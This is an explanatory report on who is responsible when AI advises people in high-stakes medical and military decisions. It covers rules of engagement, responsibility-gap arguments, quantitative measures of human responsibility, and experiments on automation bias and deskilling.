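# Rules of engagement for human and machine cooperation in high-stakes decisions: who is responsible when AI advises

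## What does it mean for AI to advise, and what would rules of engagement cover?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking, score or warning but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to flag possible disease on scans, and armed forces use them to propose targets. In armed forces, rules of engagement are orders governing when, how and on whose authority troops may use force. The phrase can also describe similar written rules for acting on AI advice, in hospitals as well as armed forces. These rules would specify in advance what the person must do with the advice and who is responsible for the result.

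Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a radiologist working at night reads the brain scan of a man who takes blood thinners and has had a fall. Software marks a small bleed, but she sees normal tissue there. If she reports a bleed that isn't there, the man's doctors will probably stop a drug that protects him from a stroke. If she reports a clear scan and the software was right, he may go home and die of the bleed.

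A commander must decide whether to strike a building that an AI system recommends as a target. The system labels it an enemy command post, with a confidence score of 87 percent, and the people inside seem likely to leave within ten minutes. He does not know which sensor reports went into the score, or whether 87 percent of targets with that score turn out to be genuine. If he waits, the occupants may direct attacks on his troops, but a strike may kill civilians if the label is wrong.

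### Advice and autonomous action

In both cases the software only advises. The 2011 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes open-loop systems, which recommend a course of action that the user can reject, from closed-loop systems, which decide and act without human oversight.

The debate over autonomous weapons has produced more precise terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, described human-in-the-loop weapons as those that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can do both on their own, while a person oversees them and can stop them. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy instead called systems that wait for a human command "semi-autonomous" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). The loop terms have since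 spread to civilian work, and RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) applies them to any task that a person either approves or supervises.

A quick way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the radiologist walks away, no report goes out, and if the commander does, no missile is fired, so both are in the loop. If the system had been set to fire after ten minutes unless the commander objected, he would have been on the loop, and the system would no longer have been advising him.

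How often the person agrees doesn't change this. Suppose the commander has approved 199 of the last 200 recommendations. The system may be excellent, or the commander may have stopped reading the recommendations, and the difference matters a good deal. Either way, each strike waited for his decision, and he could have refused it.

It is less clear that an AI is only advising when the person keeps the final say but has very little left to decide. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied such cases in an experiment. Participants oversaw a hazardous situation with help from a simulated AI that was always right. Some could choose among six actions. For others, the AI greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. With only one option left, the AI was hardly advising. Restricting the choice can prevent accidents, but it also weakens the connection between the person's conduct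 and the outcome, which was much of the reason for having a responsible person there.

Employers can narrow people's choices even when the software leaves every option available. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found that clinicians kept the final decision and the accountability for it, while the software suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies. In some management cases, though, the organisation expected staff to treat the system's recommendation as the starting point for their own judgment. A commander is in a similar position if his superiors question him only when he refuses a recommendation, even if his orders give him discretion.

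Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The commander is at risk of an error of commission. The radiologist is at risk of neither for now, because she doubts the flag in front of her, but she would have been at risk of an error of omission if the software had not flagged a bleed that she could have found herself. This report later covers experiments on how strong the tendency is and what reduces it.

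### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the radiologist rejects the flag and reports a clear scan, and the man dies of the bleed. "Who is responsible?" has several meanings, so people who argue about it are often answering different questions.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of them. Her report helped cause his death, because a different report would have kept him in hospital. The fall and the drug were also causes, and perhaps so were the repeated false alarms that had led her to distrust the software. This does not establish that she is to blame, since a person can cause harm without being at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a visitor who breaks a valuable vase because a running child has knocked him into it.

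A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it would be fair to blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most philosophical accounts share. The person must have had some control over the outcome, must have been able to know and weigh the possible consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise. The radiologist was free to report a bleed, and she knew what a missed one could do. The knowledge condition is still the difficult one. If no human reader could have seen the bleed, she could not have found it by looking harder, and her responsibility depends on whether she had reason to trust the software over her own eyes. If it was visible and she looked at the spot for only half a second, the flag makes her conduct look worse, because it had marked where to look.

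Professional responsibility concerns the duties that come with a role, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called role-responsibility. A radiologist has a duty to examine what is on the scan. She can breach that duty without hurting anyone, for instance by dismissing the flag unread when the scan happens to be clear. A professional body could still discipline her for it.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is a legal duty to compensate for harm, or exposure to punishment for it. In a negligence claim, the court would apply the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. Legal and moral responsibility overlap but are not the same. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* points out that carelessness is often enough for moral blame but not for a criminal conviction. People can also be convicted of some offences without having done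 anything morally wrong, such as a polluter who could not have known about a leak.

Accountability is different again, because it is a relationship between people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines an actor as accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and when they may face consequences. The radiologist's forum might be a hospital review board, a regulator or the man's family in court. She owes them an explanation even if she did everything right, and a good explanation can end the matter. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls this being answerable and distinguishes it from being liable. If you drive into a parked car, you must explain yourself to its owner. Explaining that you swerved to avoid a child admits the damage but removes the blame.

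However, making someone answerable creates a presumption against them that they must rebut. Under British food law, for example, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food escapes conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Similarly, a hospital that makes its radiologists alone answerable for every wrong decision about an AI flag leaves them to defend those decisions, even though it has not declared them guilty.

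Authority is separate from all of these, as *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues. The commander may have the authority to approve the strike while other people control the data, the software and the ten-minute clock. The article starts from the premise that giving a cognitive task to a system does not release a person or institution from the obligations of their role. It also takes up the researcher Madeleine Elish's warning about the "moral crumple zone", the position of a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. The premise keeps the obligation on the commander, but Elish's warning is a reason to ask what he could have done about the outcome.

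### What military rules of engagement do

Real rules of engagement are usually secret. The fullest public guide is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which four military lawyers and officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote for any country to use in training and operations. It describes the rules as issued by competent authorities to help define the circumstances and limits within which forces may pursue their objectives. The rules authorise or limit the use of force, the positioning of units and the use of particular capabilities, but they do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. They are guidance in some countries and lawful commands in others. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a later guide of the same type.

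Operations or planning staff usually write the rules with a legal adviser, and national authorities or the governing body of an international organisation approve them. The rules combine law, policy and military judgment. The US military lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook 2020* explains that a government may forbid certain targets or weapons to avoid escalation or to influence world opinion, even where the law allows them. Lawyers are heavily involved in drafting the rules, but commanders are ultimately responsible for them.

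Rules of engagement also need a default for actions they don't mention. In the Sanremo scheme, a commander who finds no rule on an action must assume that he has no authority for it, except in self-defence. The American standing rules are more permissive: apart from measures reserved to higher levels, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, until someone restricts it. Both approaches have a procedure for moving decisions up the chain of command. A Sanremo rule can be "retained", meaning it has no effect until a named senior commander activates it. Subordinates may tighten the rules they receive but never exceed them, and anyone who finds the rules unclear must ask for clarification.

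Some of the Sanremo rules already address problems similar to the commander's. One series governs how troops must identify a target. A drafter can require them to see it with their own eyes, or to use a specified number of methods from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals and an aircraft's track. Another rule in the series prohibits using information from a source that the drafter names in a blank. The list dates from 2009 and has no entry for AI, but a drafter could name an AI system in the blank.

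The handbook also contains a model checklist of eleven steps for an attack. A high score on the label "enemy command post" helps the commander with one of these steps, judging whether the target contributes to enemy military action. He must still establish whether he has authority to attack, whether the building is on a no-strike list, what harm to civilians he should expect and whether that harm would be excessive. The last step permits the attack but still requires him to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change.

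Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser, so a commander can obey every rule he received and still have attacked unlawfully. He can also break a rule that was stricter than the law and face discipline for disobedience without having committed a war crime. The rules still affect what counts as reasonable under the reasonable commander test, which judges an attack by what such a commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. If the rules required a second source and he had time to consult one, he will struggle to argue that a reasonable commander would have relied on the AI's score alone. A hospital protocol can similarly influence what a court expects of a careful radiologist.

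### What rules for AI advice would have to settle

In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Tobias Vestner proposes governing military AI with rules of this type. The same headings would work for a hospital. The entries below are examples, and a sensible drafter might choose others.

| Matter to settle | The radiologist | The commander |
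|---|---|---|
| When may the person consult the system? | For adult head scans, on scanners with which the hospital has tested it | In named areas and for named types of target |
| What must the person check? | The marked spot, on more than one view | One source that did not feed the recommendation |
| Who may override it? | The radiologist, with a written reason | The commander may always refuse; only a superior may approve a strike that the system warns against |
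| When does the decision go upward? | When she rejects a flag on a patient who takes blood thinners | When the second source disagrees, or when he expects harm to civilians |
| What goes into the record? | The flag, her own reading, the time and the software version | The recommendation, the score, the checks and the time he had |

The entries on checking and records are easy to get wrong. If the commander confirms the target with the same drone footage that produced the score, the check is not independent. If the rules require a written reason for each override but not for each agreement, agreeing is easier than overriding, and after an accident there is no record of how the person came to agree.

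The remaining question is who is responsible for which failure. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) proposes that the designer be responsible for the AI's design and performance, and the treating physician for acting on its output. RAND's commentary proposes that every organisation name one human owner, "not a committee", for each system and hold that person accountable for its performance and failures. The two proposals are compatible, since an owner inside the hospital can be responsible for choosing and maintaining software that someone else designed.

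Clean divisions like these are hard to apply to failures that several people produce together. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports, and had difficulty blaming any single person. The 2011 Stanford entry attributes much of this difficulty to unstated norms, because it is hard to say afterwards who failed to do their part without a clear view of what each party was supposed to do.

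Written rules can supply those norms, but they can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. A hospital might require its radiologists to verify every AI finding independently and then schedule only ninety seconds for each scan. Under the rule, a radiologist would be responsible for any finding she misjudged, even though the schedule gave her no way to comply. The rule would not mention the people who set the schedule.

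## Who is responsible in principle when a person acts on a machine's recommendation?

Whether it would be fair to blame a radiologist who has ninety seconds for each scan depends mainly on whether she had control over the outcome and whether she could have known what mattered. These are two of the conditions for moral responsibility, and the dispute about AI and responsibility is largely about how they apply when a machine that nobody fully understands does part of the work.

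### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine has helped to cause harm and no person can fairly be blamed. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, whose paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The maker specifies how a product will behave in normal use, and anyone who then uses it takes over responsibility for the results. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because nobody who lights a candle expects it to explode.

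Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, since the lift had altered its own settings after installation. Inspecting the program would not have helped either. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, and engineers can only infer its contents by trying inputs and watching what comes out. The argument runs as follows:

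1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can predict everything it will do.
3. For a growing class of outcomes, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly responsible.
4. Society will not give these machines up, so it will have to live with the gap or find new ways of assigning responsibility.

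Matthias thinks harm without a culprit existed before learning machines. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and the public bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing this gap in responsibility means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. That remedy has more to do with power over the firms that sell the machines than with predicting what the machines will do.

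Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Respect for the enemy demands this, he says, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The more the decision was the aircraft's own, the less reason there is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it out. Blaming the aircraft is no better, because it is hard to see what holding a machine responsible would mean. Since nobody can answer for the deaths, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* rejects this "responsibility trilemma" but accepts Sparrow's assumption that the total number of lives saved does not settle what is permissible in war.

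### Does the gap survive a human decision?

Both arguments concern machines that act. Matthias's closest example to advice is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. Its designers tuned it to miss almost no cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this as the trivial solution because the program was meant for places that had no expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Hospitals that have a qualified radiologist review the output of diagnostic software use the arrangement he dismissed.

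Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid his dilemma "in the short-to-medium term", but he expected the practice to erode. The military pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour letting them choose targets, and a human operator may become a disadvantage as the pace of battle rises.

For now, having a person make the decision seems to close the responsibility gap. The commander easily meets the control condition because he could have refused the strike, but the knowledge condition is harder to meet. Suppose the building scored at 87 percent turns out to have been a clinic. If the commander could not have discovered this in ten minutes, his ignorance looks like an excuse, and the gap reopens even though a person gave the order.

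The commander's ignorance excuses him only up to a point, because he was aware of it. A driver who speeds through fog cannot excuse herself by saying she couldn't see the road. Acting on a recommendation that one cannot check may itself be the fault, if there was a tolerable alternative. The commander could have waited, but the occupants might have directed attacks on his troops in the meantime, so his case is less clear than the driver's. His case also raises the question of how responsible the people were who decided to give him a score without its sources.

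How much control a veto gives depends on the rest of the arrangement. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) distinguishes three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. In trivial monitoring, the program proposes one route and the driver accepts or rejects it. In endpoint action, she picks from several labelled routes. In involved interaction, she says she wants to visit her brother, the program asks when and with whom, and they may settle on a train journey on another day. The commander, who can only approve or refuse one target, has the most limited of these roles. Chiodo and colleagues favour more involvement as a way to improve safety, but they also find an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system technically and attributing legal responsibility for its results. After a long exchange, it can be difficult to tell whether the driver or the program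 came up with the train journey.

### Replies from those who see no gap

Several philosophers think that there was never a responsibility gap, or that ordinary moral practice already fills it. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argued in 2017 that a gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold someone to account but there is no one whom it is fitting to hold to account to that degree. They doubt that new technology creates many such cases, because everyday ideas about accountability are robust enough to deal with it. If someone was careless in building, buying or using the machine, that person is to blame, and if no one was, the harm was an accident.

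The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Johannes Himmelreich disputes this in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. If that is true of an officer who releases a weapon and waits, it is even more clearly true of one who approves each strike. Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). He grants that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency, but argues that they exercise it in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, which leaves much less room for a gap.

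Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) goes further and argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons and demanding improvement, that can extend to new technology. This is plausible for a hospital that wants to correct its software, but it offers less to the dead man's family, who may want to know which person wronged him.

Together these replies make it unlikely that nobody will be responsible for a harmful decision made on AI advice. In many cases several people may have done something wrong, including the developer, the buyer, the manager who set the schedule and the radiologist. None of the replies shows that the radiologist deserves most of the blame. Another proposal, made for military robots, is that a person of high rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. RAND's single named owner is a similar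 idea for civilian settings. Accepting responsibility in advance guarantees that someone will have to explain what happened, but it does not put that person at fault for a malfunction they could not have prevented.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish fears that people will find someone to blame too easily, which is nearly the reverse of Matthias's fear that there would be nobody to blame. Her term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention settled on the operators or pilots, although the machinery had shaped what they could see and do. Writers on medical liability similarly call doctors who use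 AI "liability sinks".

Experiments on public opinion give the worry some support. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants who read about a collision mainly blamed the driver, rather than the car or its manufacturer, even though they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Human supervisors can therefore attract blame whether or not their supervision was effective.

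*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) found that people assign blame more even-handedly. Across three studies of driving, medical and military decisions, with 628 participants, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. If this holds outside the laboratory, whoever writes the norms has considerable influence over who is blamed. If a protocol lists six duties for the radiologist and none for the software's supplier, only the radiologist can visibly break a rule, and each breach would reduce the blame on the supplier.

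### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for the meaningful human control that people would need to be fairly answerable for a system. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system directly.

The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a commander has a strong reason not to kill civilians. If a school opens next door to a targeted building and neither the AI's recommendation nor anything else in the procedure changes, the arrangement fails to track that reason, even if the commander personally approves every strike.

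The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands the system's capabilities and likely effects. That person must also appreciate that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The commander probably fails this test, since he does not know how often a score of 87 percent is right. The officer who tested the system and approved it for use might pass.

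Tracing improves on merely requiring a human in the loop because it also covers what that person understands. It still leaves room for dispute, including over how much they must understand. An engineer may know the system's error rates while an officer knows how troops use it, but neither knows both, even though they do between them. The tracing conditions also work better as a standard for designing a system than for dividing blame among several people who each understood a little.

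Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later argued that there are four responsibility gaps, with different causes. Matthias described the culpability gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed. The other three are gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns people's duty to prevent harm. A hospital could close the culpability gap by establishing that the radiologist was careless, and still have nobody able to explain to the family why the software flagged that spot.

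### Sharing responsibility, and the people in the middle

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) study AI advice on whether a government should go to war. They suggest that "integrators", the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, might understand both its design and its use. Integrators tell developers how the system will be used and teach users what its output means. Hardly anyone notices them when they do this well. When something goes wrong, investigators tend to look for "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

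Poor integration can defeat a cipher even when its mathematics is sound, because the people using it may give the secret away. In 1942 Japanese forces kept reusing the same codeword for a location. American codebreakers arranged a false report that the island of Midway was short of water, saw the codeword in a Japanese message about it, and so learned where the attack would come. Müller and colleagues trace the failure to poor training and procedures, which were an integrator's job. In a hospital, the integrators are the people who choose the threshold at which the software raises a flag and decide whether the radiologist sees it before or after her own reading.

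Bad advice from an AI system can be harder to detect than a failed cipher, which makes blame harder to assign. When a cipher fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it, so the failure can come to light. But nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise when an AI system advises a government to strike first. An integrator for such a system can hardly be judged by results, so it is fairer to ask whether the testing was rigorous, users learned to interpret the output, and there was a plan for shutting the system down.

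The case for sharing responsibility is that several parties had control. The developer controlled the training data, the integrator the threshold and the radiologist the report, and each could be responsible for that much. The danger is that each will blame the others. Sharing works better when each party's share is settled beforehand, and it need not reduce anyone's responsibility. A badly chosen threshold, for example, does not excuse a radiologist who did not look at the marked spot.

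In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that responsibility in war remains a human affair. She draws on the word's Latin roots, which suggest pledging something in return, and treats responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to others. In that relation, the people subjected to force must count as human beings, not data points. Schwarz objects that the debate on military AI has narrowed to how to make systems comply with the law, when lawful acts may still be wrong. Her argument implies that a machine cannot be the responsible party and that a commander who followed every rule may still have to answer for the people killed. It does not settle how to divide the blame between the commander and the people who supplied his information.

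### Measuring a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, try to quantify one part of the problem in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They measure only causal responsibility, which is how much of what happens is due to the person and how much to the machine.

Their tool is entropy, which in information theory measures how uncertain an outcome is before one learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Call the AI's advice Y and the action that follows Z. The person's share is then

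Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the advice. If the advice completely determines the action, the share is 0. If the action is independent of the advice, it is 1. This is the version for a system that only sorts cases into two classes. The general formula takes in everything that the machine sensed, inferred and selected.

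Suppose the AI recommends yes in half of all cases and the person follows its advice, except for a random 5 percent of cases in which she reverses it. Half of the final decisions are still yes, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the advice can predict her action with 95 percent confidence, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or 0.29 bits. Her share is therefore 0.29. It would be 0.08 if she reversed 1 percent of cases and 0.72 if she reversed 20 percent.

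These results follow from the definition, and they show why the share is a poor guide to blame or credit. The person in the example adds only noise, and she could raise her score to 1 by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin. A radiologist who studies every scan before seeing the AI's flag, and agrees each time because both are right, scores 0, as does a colleague who accepts every flag without checking the scan. Someone who always does the opposite of the AI's advice also scores 0, because the advice perfectly predicts the action.

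The score also depends on which cases one counts. Consider again the commander who approved 199 of 200 recommended strikes, this time without the confidence scores. The AI labelled all 200 buildings as targets, so the label cannot explain why he refused one, and his share is 100 percent. If we also count 2,000 buildings that the AI did not label as targets and he left alone, his share drops to about 1 percent, although he has done nothing differently.

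Douer and Meyer designed the model mainly for comparing systems before anyone uses them, so they assume a rational person who knows how good the AI is and combines its advice with her own information in the best way. She never overrides the AI at random, and her share of responsibility depends largely on how well she can tell targets from non-targets compared with the AI. In their calculations, her share falls below 20 percent once the AI is more than twice as good as she is by the model's measure of sensitivity, and it is close to zero beyond three times. It rises again, to between 40 and 50 percent in one comparison, if she and the AI's designers disagree strongly about how serious each kind of error is, because she then has reason to distrust even a very accurate system. If time pressure is left out, her share is the same whether she must approve each action or may only stop it.

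This supports the warning that putting a human in the loop may achieve little, but it does not excuse any individual. A radiologist whose average share is 10 percent may still have been plainly negligent on the night the man died.

### Judging a single decision

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that an average cannot determine a person's responsibility in an individual case, so they add two measures for individual cases. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other, which they call reasonability, compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best available option, given what the person knew at the time.

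Douer and Meyer give an example in which a person rejects a system's warning of a signal that turns out to be real. Real signals make up a fifth of cases, and the system is somewhat better than the person at spotting them. The system's warning alone would make a signal 72 percent likely, while her own observation alone would make it 1 percent likely. Combined correctly, the two give 8 percent. On the payoffs they assume, rejecting the warning was worth 7.6 points on average and accepting it would have lost 8.4, so her reasonability is 1, the maximum, despite the outcome. Her share of the information was 79 percent. If the radiologist's view of the scan was as clear as this, she was right to report no bleed, even though the man died and his was one of the 8 percent of such cases that do have a bleed.

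These measures solve much of the problem of random overrides. Reversing sound advice on a whim gets a reasonability close to 0 when the stakes are high, while agreeing with it after a proper check gets 1. If the person's own evidence and the system's point equally strongly to the same conclusion, each receives half of the credit for the information. But someone has to supply the numbers the measures use, including how many points a death is worth in a hospital or a war. Reasonability falls exponentially with the difference in expected value, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten can turn a near tie into an apparently unreasonable choice.

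### How people judge their own share

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the original model on students. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each judged whether a rectangle on a screen came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a system's verdict. The task was harder for half of the students, and everyone worked with two systems, one right 69 percent of the time and the other 87 percent. The table compares the share of responsibility that an ideal decision-maker would have had with the average share that the students took.

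| Student's task | System | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

In the second row, students who could barely tell the rectangles apart kept overruling a system that was much better than they were. They would have done better by always following the light. A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated the result, with an actual share of 43 percent against an ideal of 12 percent. Here a higher human share of the decision was associated with worse decisions, so the problem raised in the objection about random overrides also occurs in real behaviour.

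The students also rated how much they had contributed and how far they had relied on the system. Their ratings rose and fell with their actual shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution "quite accurately". But the ratings depended most on how good the system had seemed, and less on what the students had actually contributed. Someone who works with a system that looks better than it is could therefore misjudge their own part. The task was also easy to learn from because the right answer appeared after every trial, whereas a radiologist may wait months to find out whether she was right, or may never find out.

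Other research on how responsible people feel is mixed. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes how people who share a task with an automatic system can unconsciously pass their responsibility to it, as they do with co-workers. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people decide jointly with a partner how to divide money. Whether the partner was a person or a machine had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty they felt.

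People can feel that they contributed little to a decision and still hold a human responsible for it to some degree. Douer and Meyer also asked the students whether a human aided by each system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, those with the hard task and the more accurate system rated their own contribution at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, but gave an average of 4.3 when asked whether the human remained responsible.

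## How well can people check AI advice?

The students in Douer and Meyer's experiment held the human responsible even when the software had done most of the work. A rule that makes the radiologist answerable for every AI finding does the same, and it is fair only if she can usually tell when the software is wrong. To test whether people can do this, researchers have deliberately given them bad advice.

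### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

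| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and we can't separate the two without figures for radiologists working without suggestions. A tool that is wrong 30 percent of the time is worse than most hospitals would accept, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many patients such errors would affect. It is still striking that the radiologists kept following a tool this bad.

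Language models can mislead doctors too, even doctors trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

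Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to gave the first group an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The doctor's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which the second group's advice had no errors. If the errors did not affect reasoning scores in those three cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the loss was probably larger for doctors who read the flawed advice.

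This trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors who got bad advice would have done better with none. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that they would. Correct advice greatly improved the participants' decisions, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below its starting level. Junior and non-specialist staff are more likely to agree with wrong advice, though they may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. A hospital that gives the software to its newest doctors could therefore see both the largest benefit and the most uncaught errors.

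Evidence from a clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The doctors who had the chatbot do not seem to have copied it wholesale, but the study did not test whether they would notice a serious error.

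### A military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participants' overconfidence and whether the researchers had described the aid as highly competent.

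If officers behave in the same way, a short briefing on AI could make the commander more likely to accept a recommendation than no briefing would. Officers may well behave differently, because the participants had no military training, no superior to answer to and no lives depending on their decisions. But a trained officer may know more about aircraft than any of the participants and still know nothing about how the software reached its answer.

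### Losing the skill to check

A person who can catch errors today may lose that ability after several years of working with the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The clinics they studied had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

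The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced with 648 from afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the lower rate, doctors miss about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found an adenoma. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that every participating doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

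The doctors may have become less skilled, or they may have looked less carefully because they were used to having help. Something else may have changed between the two periods. The researchers still found the effect after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods. If doctors had begun to save the AI for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths.

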